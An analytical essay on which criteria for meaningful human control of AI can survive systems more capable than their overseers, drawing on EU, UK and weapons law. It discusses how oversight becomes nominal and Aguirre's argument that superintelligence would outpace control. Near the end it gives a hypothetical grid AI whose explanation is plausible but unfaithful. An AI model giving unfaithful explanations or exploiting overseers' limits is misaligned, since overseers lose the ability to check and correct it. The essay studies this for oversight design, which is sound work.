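# Which criteria for meaningful human control could survive AI more capable than its overseers

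## When is human control of an automated system real, and when is it nominal?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep real influence over what an automated system does. Versions of it appear in laws on automated decisions, international talks on autonomous weapons and research on AI safety, though they differ on what the people must be able to do. The requirement specifies "meaningful" control because a person can be called a supervisor without influencing what the system does. That risk grows when the system outperforms its supervisors.

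Suppose an AI system runs the switching on a regional power grid and issues 2,000 orders a day, such as opening a breaker or moving load to another line. Each order takes effect unless the operator on duty refuses it. The operator is the overseer, meaning the person or body whose job is to supervise a system and who can, at least formally, change what it does. On paper the operator has complete control, because they may refuse any order, but they have time to study only 40 of the 2,000 properly.

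Now suppose that 20 of the day's orders would damage equipment or black out a district. If the operator checks 40 orders at random and never misjudges one, they will catch an average of 0.4 of these harmful orders a day. The operator has the right to refuse any order, but this prevents only 2 per cent of the harm. On about two days in three, the operator doesn't see any of the harmful orders.

The 2 per cent could easily fall to zero. The operator's refusal might arrive after the breaker has moved. The operator might have learnt over months that the orders are nearly always fine, and stopped reading them. Or the operator might read only the system's own note on each order, which recommends approval, and follow it. Control of this sort is nominal because it exists on paper but makes no difference to whether bad outcomes occur. In each case, the control room's log would look much the same,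 showing that an operator was present and had the right to refuse.

Counting refusals does not show whether control is real either, because control depends on what the operator would have done with a bad order. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, discuss the overseer who watches and deliberately lets an output pass. That person makes no causal difference to the output, but the watching still serves a purpose because the overseer would have refused a defective output. A day without refusals on the grid may therefore mean perfect control of a system that behaved well, or no control at all.

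### Three tests of real control

The following working tests are condensed from published accounts of what makes oversight effective. No law or paper states them in quite this form.

- Power: the overseer's choice changes what the system does.
- Discrimination: the overseer's choice differs according to whether the system is acting well or badly.
- Independence: the overseer's choice is not itself produced by the system.

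Much of this comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derives four conditions a person must meet to serve it. The first is causal power, the ability to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. The second is epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the situation. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on any of the available courses of action and carry it through. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning aims that suit the role. The grid operator therefore needs a breaker that responds and some way of knowing which order is bad and that refusing it will help. They must also be awake and want to keep the grid safe more than they want a quiet shift. The paper treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and offers its account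 as one workable conception among several.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. It treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for signs of trouble until the evidence is strong enough to justify acting. It defines intervention as causal influence over the system.

Signal detection also gives a simple measure of discrimination. Let *h* be the share of bad orders that the operator refuses and *f* the share of good orders refused. If the operator's choices carry information about the orders, *h* is greater than *f*. An operator who refuses nothing scores zero on both, one who refuses everything scores 1 on both, and one who tosses a coin scores a half on both. The difference *h* − *f* is zero for all three, even though the operator who refuses everything has a great deal of power over the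 system and stops every bad order, while also shutting off the power supply. The careful operator who studies a random 40 has an *h* of 0.02 and an *f* of zero.

Power combines causal power with the part of self-control that concerns following through. A person does not gain power from what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, choices that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work. They add that extreme time pressure can have the same effect, because a person may be unable to use an override that is available for a split second.

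Discrimination combines epistemic access, fitting intentions and the part of self-control that concerns attention. Combining them does no harm when we judge whether control is real, because an operator who cannot recognise a bad order will refuse the same orders as one who recognises it but does not care. To repair control, however, we have to separate the conditions again, since the first operator needs better instruments and the second needs to be replaced.

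Independence is less obvious because it is not one of the four conditions. Sterz and her co-authors treat it as a factor that helps or harms epistemic access. A judge who sees a program's high risk score for a defendant becomes more alert to whatever fits the score. Baum and Laux go further, arguing that effective oversight requires the overseer to be able to assess the system at least partly independently of it. Their example is a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, the system's predictions have shaped the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger, even when the clinician overrides an alert.

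An operator can score well on discrimination without judging orders independently. Suppose the grid system marks the orders that it rates as doubtful, and the operator refuses exactly those. As long as the marks are accurate, *h* is high and *f* is low. Then a sensor fails, and the system issues a bad order without a mark because its data about the grid is wrong. The operator lets it through. The past record covered only the faults that the system reported, so it held no information about faults that the system would miss or conceal. In principle, a good enough measure of discrimination would include those cases, but in practice nobody has a list of them, so independence needs a separate test.

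An operator's independence from the automated system is also a matter of degree. No operator can know the state of a power grid without instruments, and some of those instruments will supply data to both the operator and the system. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by other means.

Requiring the operator's approval before any order takes effect would give the operator more power over the grid. In Baum and Laux's terms, it turns the human from a switch, which can redirect a process that runs by default, into a gate, without which nothing happens. But 2,000 approvals in an eight-hour shift leave about 14 seconds for each, whereas 40 would leave 12 minutes for each, and an operator who has to approve orders that often will probably do so without looking. Baum and Laux do not consider a person an overseer if they must approve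 every decision and do so without real judgement.

The tests measure control but do not settle who is to blame. Sterz and her co-authors hold that their first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. By that standard, an operator who does not know about the orders is not responsible for them, though an organisation may still hold the operator responsible. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it, and so create an illusion of human control.

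### More capable in what respect?

The grid operator's trouble so far has been a shortage of time. An AI system can outstrip its overseer in other ways, and the capability gap, the system's advantage over its overseer, has four dimensions that can grow separately:

- Knowledge: the system has live readings from every substation, and the operator has a summary screen.
- Judgement: from the same readings, the system can predict that opening a line in the north will overload a transformer in the south three steps later, and the operator cannot.
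- Speed and volume: the system issues 2,000 orders in the time the operator needs to study 40, and some of them take effect in under a second.
- Persuasion: when the operator doubts an order, the system can produce a case for it that the operator will find convincing whether or not the order is sound.

Proposals for meaningful control fall into three groups. A comprehension criterion requires that a human understand each decision, or the grounds for it, before it takes effect. A veto criterion requires that a human be able to refuse, stop or reverse a decision, whether or not they understand it. A verification criterion requires that the system's work, or the process behind it, pass checks that a less capable party can rely on, with or without help from other AI systems.

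Whether each of these survives depends on whether the AI exceeds its overseers in volume or in judgement. The grid company can close a gap in volume by hiring 49 more operators, so that each takes 40 orders and someone studies every one. More operators would not close a gap in judgement, because fifty people who cannot foresee the overloaded transformer are no better placed than one.

An operator can still veto orders from a system with better judgement, but may no longer know when to do so. If an order takes effect in half a second, however, the operator has no time to refuse it. A fixed check that blocks any order exceeding a line's rated load runs at machine speed and can't be persuaded to make an exception, but it passes every harmful order that stays within the ratings. A claim that a form of control fails against a more capable system is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how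 the system is more capable, such as in speed, judgement or persuasion.

### Where AI already outstrips its reviewers

Part of the gap already exists, most clearly in the volume of work to be reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code. Human review of code has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Outside the AI laboratories, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of proposed code changes at one mid-sized software company grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold.

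These figures do not imply that the code is too hard for a competent engineer with time to read it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume could overwhelm human oversight long before AI output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They also discuss Anthropic's statement that in August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. They observe that the human can do all of this without understanding the work. So the human has power in the sense of the first test, but we can't tell from the description whether the arrangement meets the other two.

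Some mathematics may also show a gap in knowledge or judgement. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, most of them written by an unreleased model. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Later that month the company announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying modern physics, is mathematically sound. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

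An unreadable paper is weak evidence of superior ability, because bad writing can also make a paper unreadable. The October papers also contained ordinary mistakes. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others a day after the release. Experts usually need months or years to review a major result, so it is too early to tell how many of these proofs specialists cannot understand and how many they have not had time to read.

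People still seem to be ahead in what Anthropic calls research taste, the judgement to decide which problems are worth solving. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic still sees large gaps in performance there. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people, though this could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Anthropic sells the systems in question, and their capabilities are still changing. Even so, OpenAI's work in mathematics is consistent with these statements. The company put about 4,000 problems to its model and judged which results were significant enough to publish, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

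The comparable operator of a power grid would still decide which districts must never lose power, but could no longer keep up with the orders that supply them. On this evidence, a system that also has better judgement than the operator about which districts to protect is still a future possibility.

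## What criteria have been proposed, and what does each require of the human?

If the grid company worked in the European Union, its switching system would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act puts safety components of the electricity supply in that class, along with many systems used in hiring, lending and policing. Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that builds the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026).

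### The five clauses of Article 14

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do. The first three clauses concern what the overseer knows, so they are comprehension criteria:

- (a) "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, and monitor it for anomalies
- (b) "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on its output, which psychologists call automation bias
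- (c) "correctly interpret" its output, for example with the interpretation tools available

The other two are veto criteria:

- (d) decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse the output"
- (e) intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar

Clause (a) fits only loosely in its family because it concerns the system in general. A grid operator could know that the system forecasts demand badly in heatwaves and still not understand any of the day's 2,000 orders. Clause (c) comes closer to requiring the operator to understand each order. Clause (b) concerns the operator's own habits, which a person can know about without resisting. An operator who has taken a course on automation bias may still let the 1,400th order through unread.

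*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines how hard it would be to enforce this awareness requirement. It also argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. On the grid, the main cause is that one operator faces 2,000 orders, and the power company decides how many operators to hire.

The veto clauses also require someone to provide a stop button and work out in advance how to halt the system safely at each stage. If the operator halts it after it has opened one line but before it has closed another, a district may lose its electricity. The power to reverse an output has physical limits too, since an operator can close a breaker again but can't restore a burnt-out transformer.

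Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, though EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Requiring separate checks comes close to the independence test, at least between the two checkers. The rule makes sense because people can compare two photographs for themselves.

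Paragraph 2 makes the overseer's job harder than the list suggests. It requires oversight to prevent or minimise risks, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as risk management and testing for accuracy. The overseer will therefore tend to face the faults that testing did not reveal.

Article 14 adjusts these duties to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, but does not mention the relative abilities of the system and its overseer. If no available person or tool can interpret an output correctly, then on a strict reading people cannot oversee the system effectively, and the provider may not put it on the market. On a looser reading, the provider has to do only what is "appropriate and proportionate", a qualification that applies to all five clauses, so it could offer whatever interpretation is feasible.

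No court has had to choose between these readings, because the duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring and electricity supply, and a year later for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

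### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced this test when it rewrote the law's rules on automated decisions, which cover significant decisions such as refusing someone credit or a benefit. The new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

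A solely automated decision is usually lawful, but the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator describing this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation that can point to a meaningful reviewer does not have to provide those safeguards, so it has a reason to overstate its reviewers' role.

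The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's traits or behaviour. It also allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to declare by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A case could then pass or fail the legal test regardless of what the reviewer is able to do.

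For now the fullest interpretation is a draft of 31 March 2026 from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria, which it does not present as exhaustive. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
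- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests

The first three criteria concern power and the last two concern comprehension. The reviewer should apply them to every decision before it takes effect. Under the ICO draft, ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If a lender's system decides 2,000 loan applications and a loan officer studies 40 of them at random, the other 1,960 decisions are solely automated. Designing or building the system does not count as human involvement either, since that happens long before anyone applies for a loan.

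One of the draft's examples passes the test. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager can review the data because attendance records are easy to read. The ICO concedes that profiling is often complex, which makes it hard for reviewers to fully explain or challenge an outcome. It advises organisations to assess their profiling critically.

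If a qualified reviewer still cannot follow the profile, the fourth criterion seems to fail and the decision becomes solely automated. The applicant may then ask for human intervention. An older ICO post quotes European guidance that the person who intervenes must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". But that person has to review the same profile, so a second review helps much less when neither reviewer can follow the system's reasoning than it can when the first reviewer only lacked time or authority.

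Inside Privacy reports that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Many said their tools supported human decisions, but the ICO found that often no human was meaningfully involved. The employers took part voluntarily, so they may not be typical.

Survey results are more reassuring. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations that use AI said they check automated outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking and 2 per cent reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported and include AI that makes no decisions about people. They also don't show whether the people who look at the outputs would refuse a bad one.

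Police and intelligence services work under different tests. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, as amended, a police force may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The review can therefore come after the decision has taken effect.

For the intelligence services, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. This is a minimal veto criterion, since it requires that a human be able to intervene but not that they review the decision. A grid operator who can refuse any of 2,000 orders but has time to study only 40 would satisfy it for all 2,000.

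The ICO has not finalised its guidance on the general test. Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* gave summer 2026 as the expected date for the final version, but the ICO's July 2026 plan gives winter 2026. In late November, the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027 at the earliest.

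The regulator has also started to address AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* summarises an ICO report of 13 November 2026. According to the report, an advertiser that uses agents should understand their objectives, the kinds of personal data they can access, the actions they can take and the stages at which a person can intervene. Reviewing a campaign's results afterwards is not enough. Requiring people to know an agent's limits is closer to a verification criterion than requiring them to review every decision would be.

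### Control of weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets using sensor data, and that person may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013, calling for such control over each individual attack. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the reasoning in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Their first premise is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. Their second is that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without clearly understanding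 the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense.

The United States prefers the term "human judgment" to "human control". Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva weapons talks, the US delegation distinguished judgement from control. An operator who approves each recommended strike by reflex might control every function of a weapon yet exercise almost no judgement.

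The American standard also allows people to exercise judgement earlier. A commander may decide where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon that will later choose the specific target itself. The ICO's draft requires a review of each decision, so it would not allow an equivalent arrangement for loans. The American directive partly compensates for the earlier judgement by requiring rigorous testing to verify hardware and software.

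Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), start from the purpose of control and give the human three roles. A "fail-safe actor" helps prevent a weapon's action from becoming an indiscriminate attack. An "accountability attractor" is someone a court can hold responsible for a war crime. A "moral agency enactor" ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

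How much control these roles demand depends on the weapon and its use. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the top level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the next three levels, in descending order, the person chooses from a program's list of targets, approves a target the program has picked, or has a limited time to veto the attack. At the bottom level, no person takes part. Amoroso and Tamburrini apply the stricter levels by default, because it is uncertain how autonomous weapons will behave, and allow only exceptions that states have agreed on and listed.

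A capability gap would affect the human's three roles differently. If a weapon tells soldiers from civilians better than its operator does, the operator becomes a poor fail-safe and may stop more lawful attacks than unlawful ones. Holding a human accountable becomes harder to defend, because a court could still identify the officer who approved the strike but would be blaming someone who could not have known it was wrong. The role of moral agent is unaffected, because a person can still make a decision that a machine would have made better.

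States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles that keep humans responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. The principles allow people and machines to interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life.

A group of government experts then worked on a fuller text. Its 2025 working draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with the campaigners' term and leaves out "meaningful". According to Anews, the group reached consensus in 2026 on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, urged states to turn those elements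 into a treaty within a year.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November and ended early on the 21st with a weaker result. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether that instrument should be binding, but Anews reports that the conference gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The experts' wording on human control therefore remains non-binding material for further talks.

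The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions in its 2021 position include limits on the types of target and on how long, where and at what scale a weapon operates. The position also calls for human supervision, so that a person can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. An army can set a limit on area or duration beforehand, and the limit will hold even if nobody can judge the individual strike.

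### A list written for superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, starts with an overseer who is far less able than the system. His paper *Control Inversion* (2025) concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Its summary, *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create*, defines meaningful human control by five properties:

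- comprehensibility
- goal modification
- behavioural boundaries
- decision override
- emergency shutdown

Comprehensibility falls under comprehension, and override and shutdown fall under veto. Goal modification goes further than a veto, because people who can change a system's aims decide what it does next as well as what it stops doing. Behavioural boundaries fall under verification if someone can check that the system stays within them.

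Aguirre requires all five and argues that people could not in practice secure them over a superintelligence. Control would be a contest against a faster and more strategic opponent. Even a perfectly aligned system would outpace its overseers, as a company would outpace a chief executive who lived at one-fiftieth of its speed. Competition also rewards developers for delegating more to AI and weakens their precautions.

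The strict definition makes Aguirre's conclusion easier to reach, because if nobody can comprehend a superintelligence, it fails the definition even if the emergency shutdown works perfectly. A reader mainly concerned with preventing a catastrophe might settle for boundaries and a reliable shutdown. To persuade that reader, Aguirre has to show that these would fail too, and his argument about a strategic opponent bears on this more directly than his argument about speed and complexity. He allows that a path to control might exist in theory through formally verified systems, which are mathematically proven to meet a specification, but he thinks it would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

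### The criteria sorted by what the human must be able to do

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two criteria, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Tracing requires that its behaviour lead back to a person who understands it and is answerable for it. *Human Control* (Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, 2023) formally defines control over shutdown and includes the human's judgement about when to ask for shutdown.

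| Source | Requirement | What the human must be able to do | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(a)–(c) | "properly understand", "remain aware", "correctly interpret" | Know the system's limits, notice their own over-reliance and read the output correctly | Comprehension |
| Article 14(4)(d)–(e) | "disregard, override or reverse"; halt "in a safe state" | Refuse or undo an output, or stop the system safely | Veto |
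| Article 14(5) | Two people have "separately verified and confirmed" a match | Identify the person themselves | Comprehension |
| ICO draft | "discretion and authority to alter the decision", with an understanding of the system's logic | Follow the grounds for each decision and change it in time | Comprehension and veto |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, intelligence services | An opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision" | Say no | Veto |
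| US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Judge when force is justified, using a weapon that has passed its tests | Comprehension and verification |
| Expert group's 2025 draft | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Judge and direct the use of force, to a degree that varies with context | Comprehension and veto |
| ICRC, 2021 | Limits on targets, duration, area and scale; "timely intervention and deactivation" | Set limits beforehand and stop the weapon in time | Verification and veto |
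| Amoroso and Tamburrini | "fail-safe actor", "accountability attractor", "moral agency enactor" | Notice an unlawful attack, prevent it and answer for the decision | Comprehension and veto |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking and tracing | Understand the system and answer for it | Comprehension, plus a condition on the system itself |
| Carey and Everitt | Control over shutdown | Ask for shutdown when continuing would be worse | Veto |
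| Aguirre's summary | Five properties, from comprehensibility to emergency shutdown | Understand, redirect, limit, override and stop the system | All three |

Most of these texts draw on more than one family, which affects what happens when part of a criterion fails. Suppose a credit system weighs thousands of signals in ways no loan officer can follow. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, so Article 14 would apply from December 2027. The officer could not correctly interpret the output under clause (c), but could still override it under clause (d) and stop the system under clause (e). A bank might present this as compliance with most of the list, and the officer could pass as an overseer in the EU. Under the UK ICO's draft, an officer who does not understand the system's logic is not meaningfully involved, so the decision would count as solely automated.

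Few of the texts provide for an overseer who is worse at the task than the system. The 2018 US working paper suggests that computers may perform some functions better than people, so that the appropriate level of human judgement varies, and it would leave those functions to the machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini respond to uncertainty about the machine with stricter human control, and the ICRC would ban weapons that are too unpredictable to use. Aguirre doubts that anyone can control the most capable systems at all.

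Neither Article 14 nor the ICO's draft has a rule for an overseer who is trained and attentive but still less able than the system. Both treat a lack of understanding as something training or better tools can fix.

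## Can people understand each decision of a system that outstrips them?

A comprehension criterion can fail because the overseer has no time to study each decision, has lost the skill to judge it, or faces reasoning that no person could follow. The grid company could find out which problem it has by pausing the system at one order and giving the operator a week to study it. If the operator then understands the order, the problem was volume or speed. If only an engineer who runs a network by hand understands it, the problem is the operator's skill. If the country's best engineers cannot explain the order after months of work, it is probably beyond present human understanding, though they might still work it out later.

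These failures arise at different times and need different remedies. Volume is already a problem in software, and more staff or a slower system would relieve it. People lose skills over months and years of disuse, but practice can maintain them. There is no dependable remedy when the content is beyond people's understanding, and the clearest present example is the inner workings of AI models.

### An executive at one-fiftieth speed

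Aguirre's *Control Inversion* describes a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of her company's speed. Her 40-hour week covers 2,000 company hours, about what a full-time employee works in a year. If the company works around the clock, as software can, it does another 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks, during her eight hours of sleep. When she takes ten minutes to answer a question, the company waits more than eight hours.

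If the company needs one decision from her in each of its 2,000 hours, she can give each decision 72 seconds. If each needs an hour of thought, she can make only 40 and must leave the other 98 per cent to the company, the same proportion that the grid operator leaves unstudied.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes what happens next in Aguirre's story. The employees mean well, but waiting for the executive would slow everything to her pace, so they develop bureaucratic ways around her. They might send her summaries with a recommended answer, or treat her silence as approval. She can still overrule anyone, but she knows only what the employees choose to tell her. Her decisions therefore fail the independence test even though nobody has tried to deceive her. The argument thus applies to a well-behaved AI system as well as to a hostile one.

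A factor of fifty may be too low. Aguirre (2023) suggests in *Keep the Future Human* that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. At 200 times the executive's speed, the company would do four years of work in one of her weeks.

Hiring more executives would help with independent decisions, just as hiring more operators would on the grid. But if each decision depends on the result of the last, extra people can't speed up the process. A chain of 100 such decisions, with an hour of human thought for each, takes 100 human hours and 5,000 company hours, however many executives there are. Similarly, grid operators could not divide up the work of restoring power after a blackout, because each step changes what is safe to do next.

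The analogy leaves out that executives of ordinary companies don't understand every decision either, and people do not usually conclude that they have lost control. Executives rely on budgets, policies, accounts and colleagues who think roughly as fast as they do. Overseers can also pause software in a way that executives cannot pause a company of people. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests that the speed or scope of a system's autonomous decisions may need to be reduced to match what supervisors can handle. Aguirre's argument therefore shows that nobody can both understand each decision and get the full benefit of a much faster system, but it does not settle which to give up.

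Some software developers are already moving towards the executive's position. Bodkin and colleagues cite the stages of AI adoption described by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In the final stage, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, Claude starts most of them, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny said Anthropic was one stage short of this and moving towards it.

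The same paper examines how human attention has changed in the public code of 224 organisations, many of them AI developers, which accepted between 54,000 and 162,000 code changes in each quarter studied. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183 per cent. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of their earlier rate where the researchers detected no use of AI, and to 36 per cent where they did. If these figures held for the same projects, reviewers would be writing at least as many comments as before, but across nearly three times as much code.

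A fall in comments is only indirect evidence that understanding fell. The code may have become cleaner, or automated reviewers may have taken over the routine remarks. Where the researchers detected no AI, the share of changes that received any human review stayed at about 80 per cent, so a manager who tracked that share would have seen no decline. Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of those changes in the full sample and about 40 per cent in projects that stayed active throughout, compared with about half in early 2024.

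### What supervising does to the supervisor

Slowing the system gives overseers time, but they also need the skill to use that time. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and lose touch with the situation, so they are least prepared to step in when the machine fails.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make this worse. An agent asks its user to approve one action after another, and the user, who is also trying to get a job done, stops paying close attention. Users then gather less evidence, consider fewer alternatives and gradually lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. People who learn a job with an agent's help may never acquire those skills. Developers also commonly train AI models on human feedback,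 so careless approvals could reinforce the behaviour that users failed to question.

Their paper argues a position using other people's studies, some of which measure automation bias and others loss of skill. These are separate problems, because a person can suffer from automation bias and still know how to do the work.

A study by Wang and colleagues (2023) shows automation bias in medicine. According to Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), 40 clinicians in the study examined MRI scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, which helps stabilise the knee. The study used a randomised crossover design, in which each participant works under every condition in a random order. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance.

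That figure is a share of the errors and doesn't measure how many there were. If clinicians misread 22 of 200 scans with AI help, automation bias would account for ten of the 22. The same clinicians might have misread 30 scans without help, in which case the AI would have improved their accuracy overall. But a clinician who follows the AI gives little protection to a patient whose scan it misreads, and catching such cases is the reason for having an overseer.

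The most direct evidence on skill comes from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues summarise. Software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Using AI did not make them significantly faster on average, and it impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, all of which a developer needs to review an AI's code. The experiments tested how well people learned new skills, so they don't show how quickly an experienced engineer would lose skills acquired long ago. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who relied on language models to write essays remembered less of the work and were less mentally engaged in it.

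If these results carry over to the grid, the company might not notice the loss for years. When it first automates the switching, its operators can recognise a strange order because they have run the network by hand, but their replacements will only ever have watched the system. When the last experienced operator retires, the company also loses the person best able to train the others.

The decline is avoidable. Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that make people stop and think at important points, rotation between tasks, and work routines that preserve skill. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The grid company could also have its operators run part of the network by hand on one shift in ten. That would preserve their ability to judge orders a good human operator might have given,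 but it would not enable anyone to foresee an overload that only the system can predict.

### When the content itself is too hard

People often understand solutions that they could not have found, so a system can have better judgement than its overseers and still be comprehensible to them. An engineer who would never have thought of a certain switching sequence may follow it easily once someone lays out the steps. Comprehension fails when nobody can reduce the grounds for a decision to steps that a person can follow, and this can happen even if the decision itself is simple. For example, the instruction "Open breaker 12" is clear, but the reason for it may lie in a pattern across 50,000 sensor readings.

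AI developers already face this problem with their own models. They can explain what data they used and how they trained a model, but usually not why it produced a particular output. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, observe that designers do not deliberately write a model's behaviour into its code, and that nobody can yet work it out from the code and the model's many tuned parameters. According to Mitchell and colleagues, even a simple question, such as why an agent chose one tool over another, can be impossible to answer in practice.

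People already cannot meet a requirement to understand the grounds for each decision by such systems, or by the credit model that no loan officer can follow, unless an explanation can supply those grounds.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person who reads it, and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. Suppose the grid system opens a line and explains that a transformer was close to overloading. The operator checks the transformer, finds it was running hot, and approves the order. But the system may have opened the line because customers in that district rarely complain, and complaints lowered its score in training. The explanation would then be plausible, and true of the transformer, but unfaithful.

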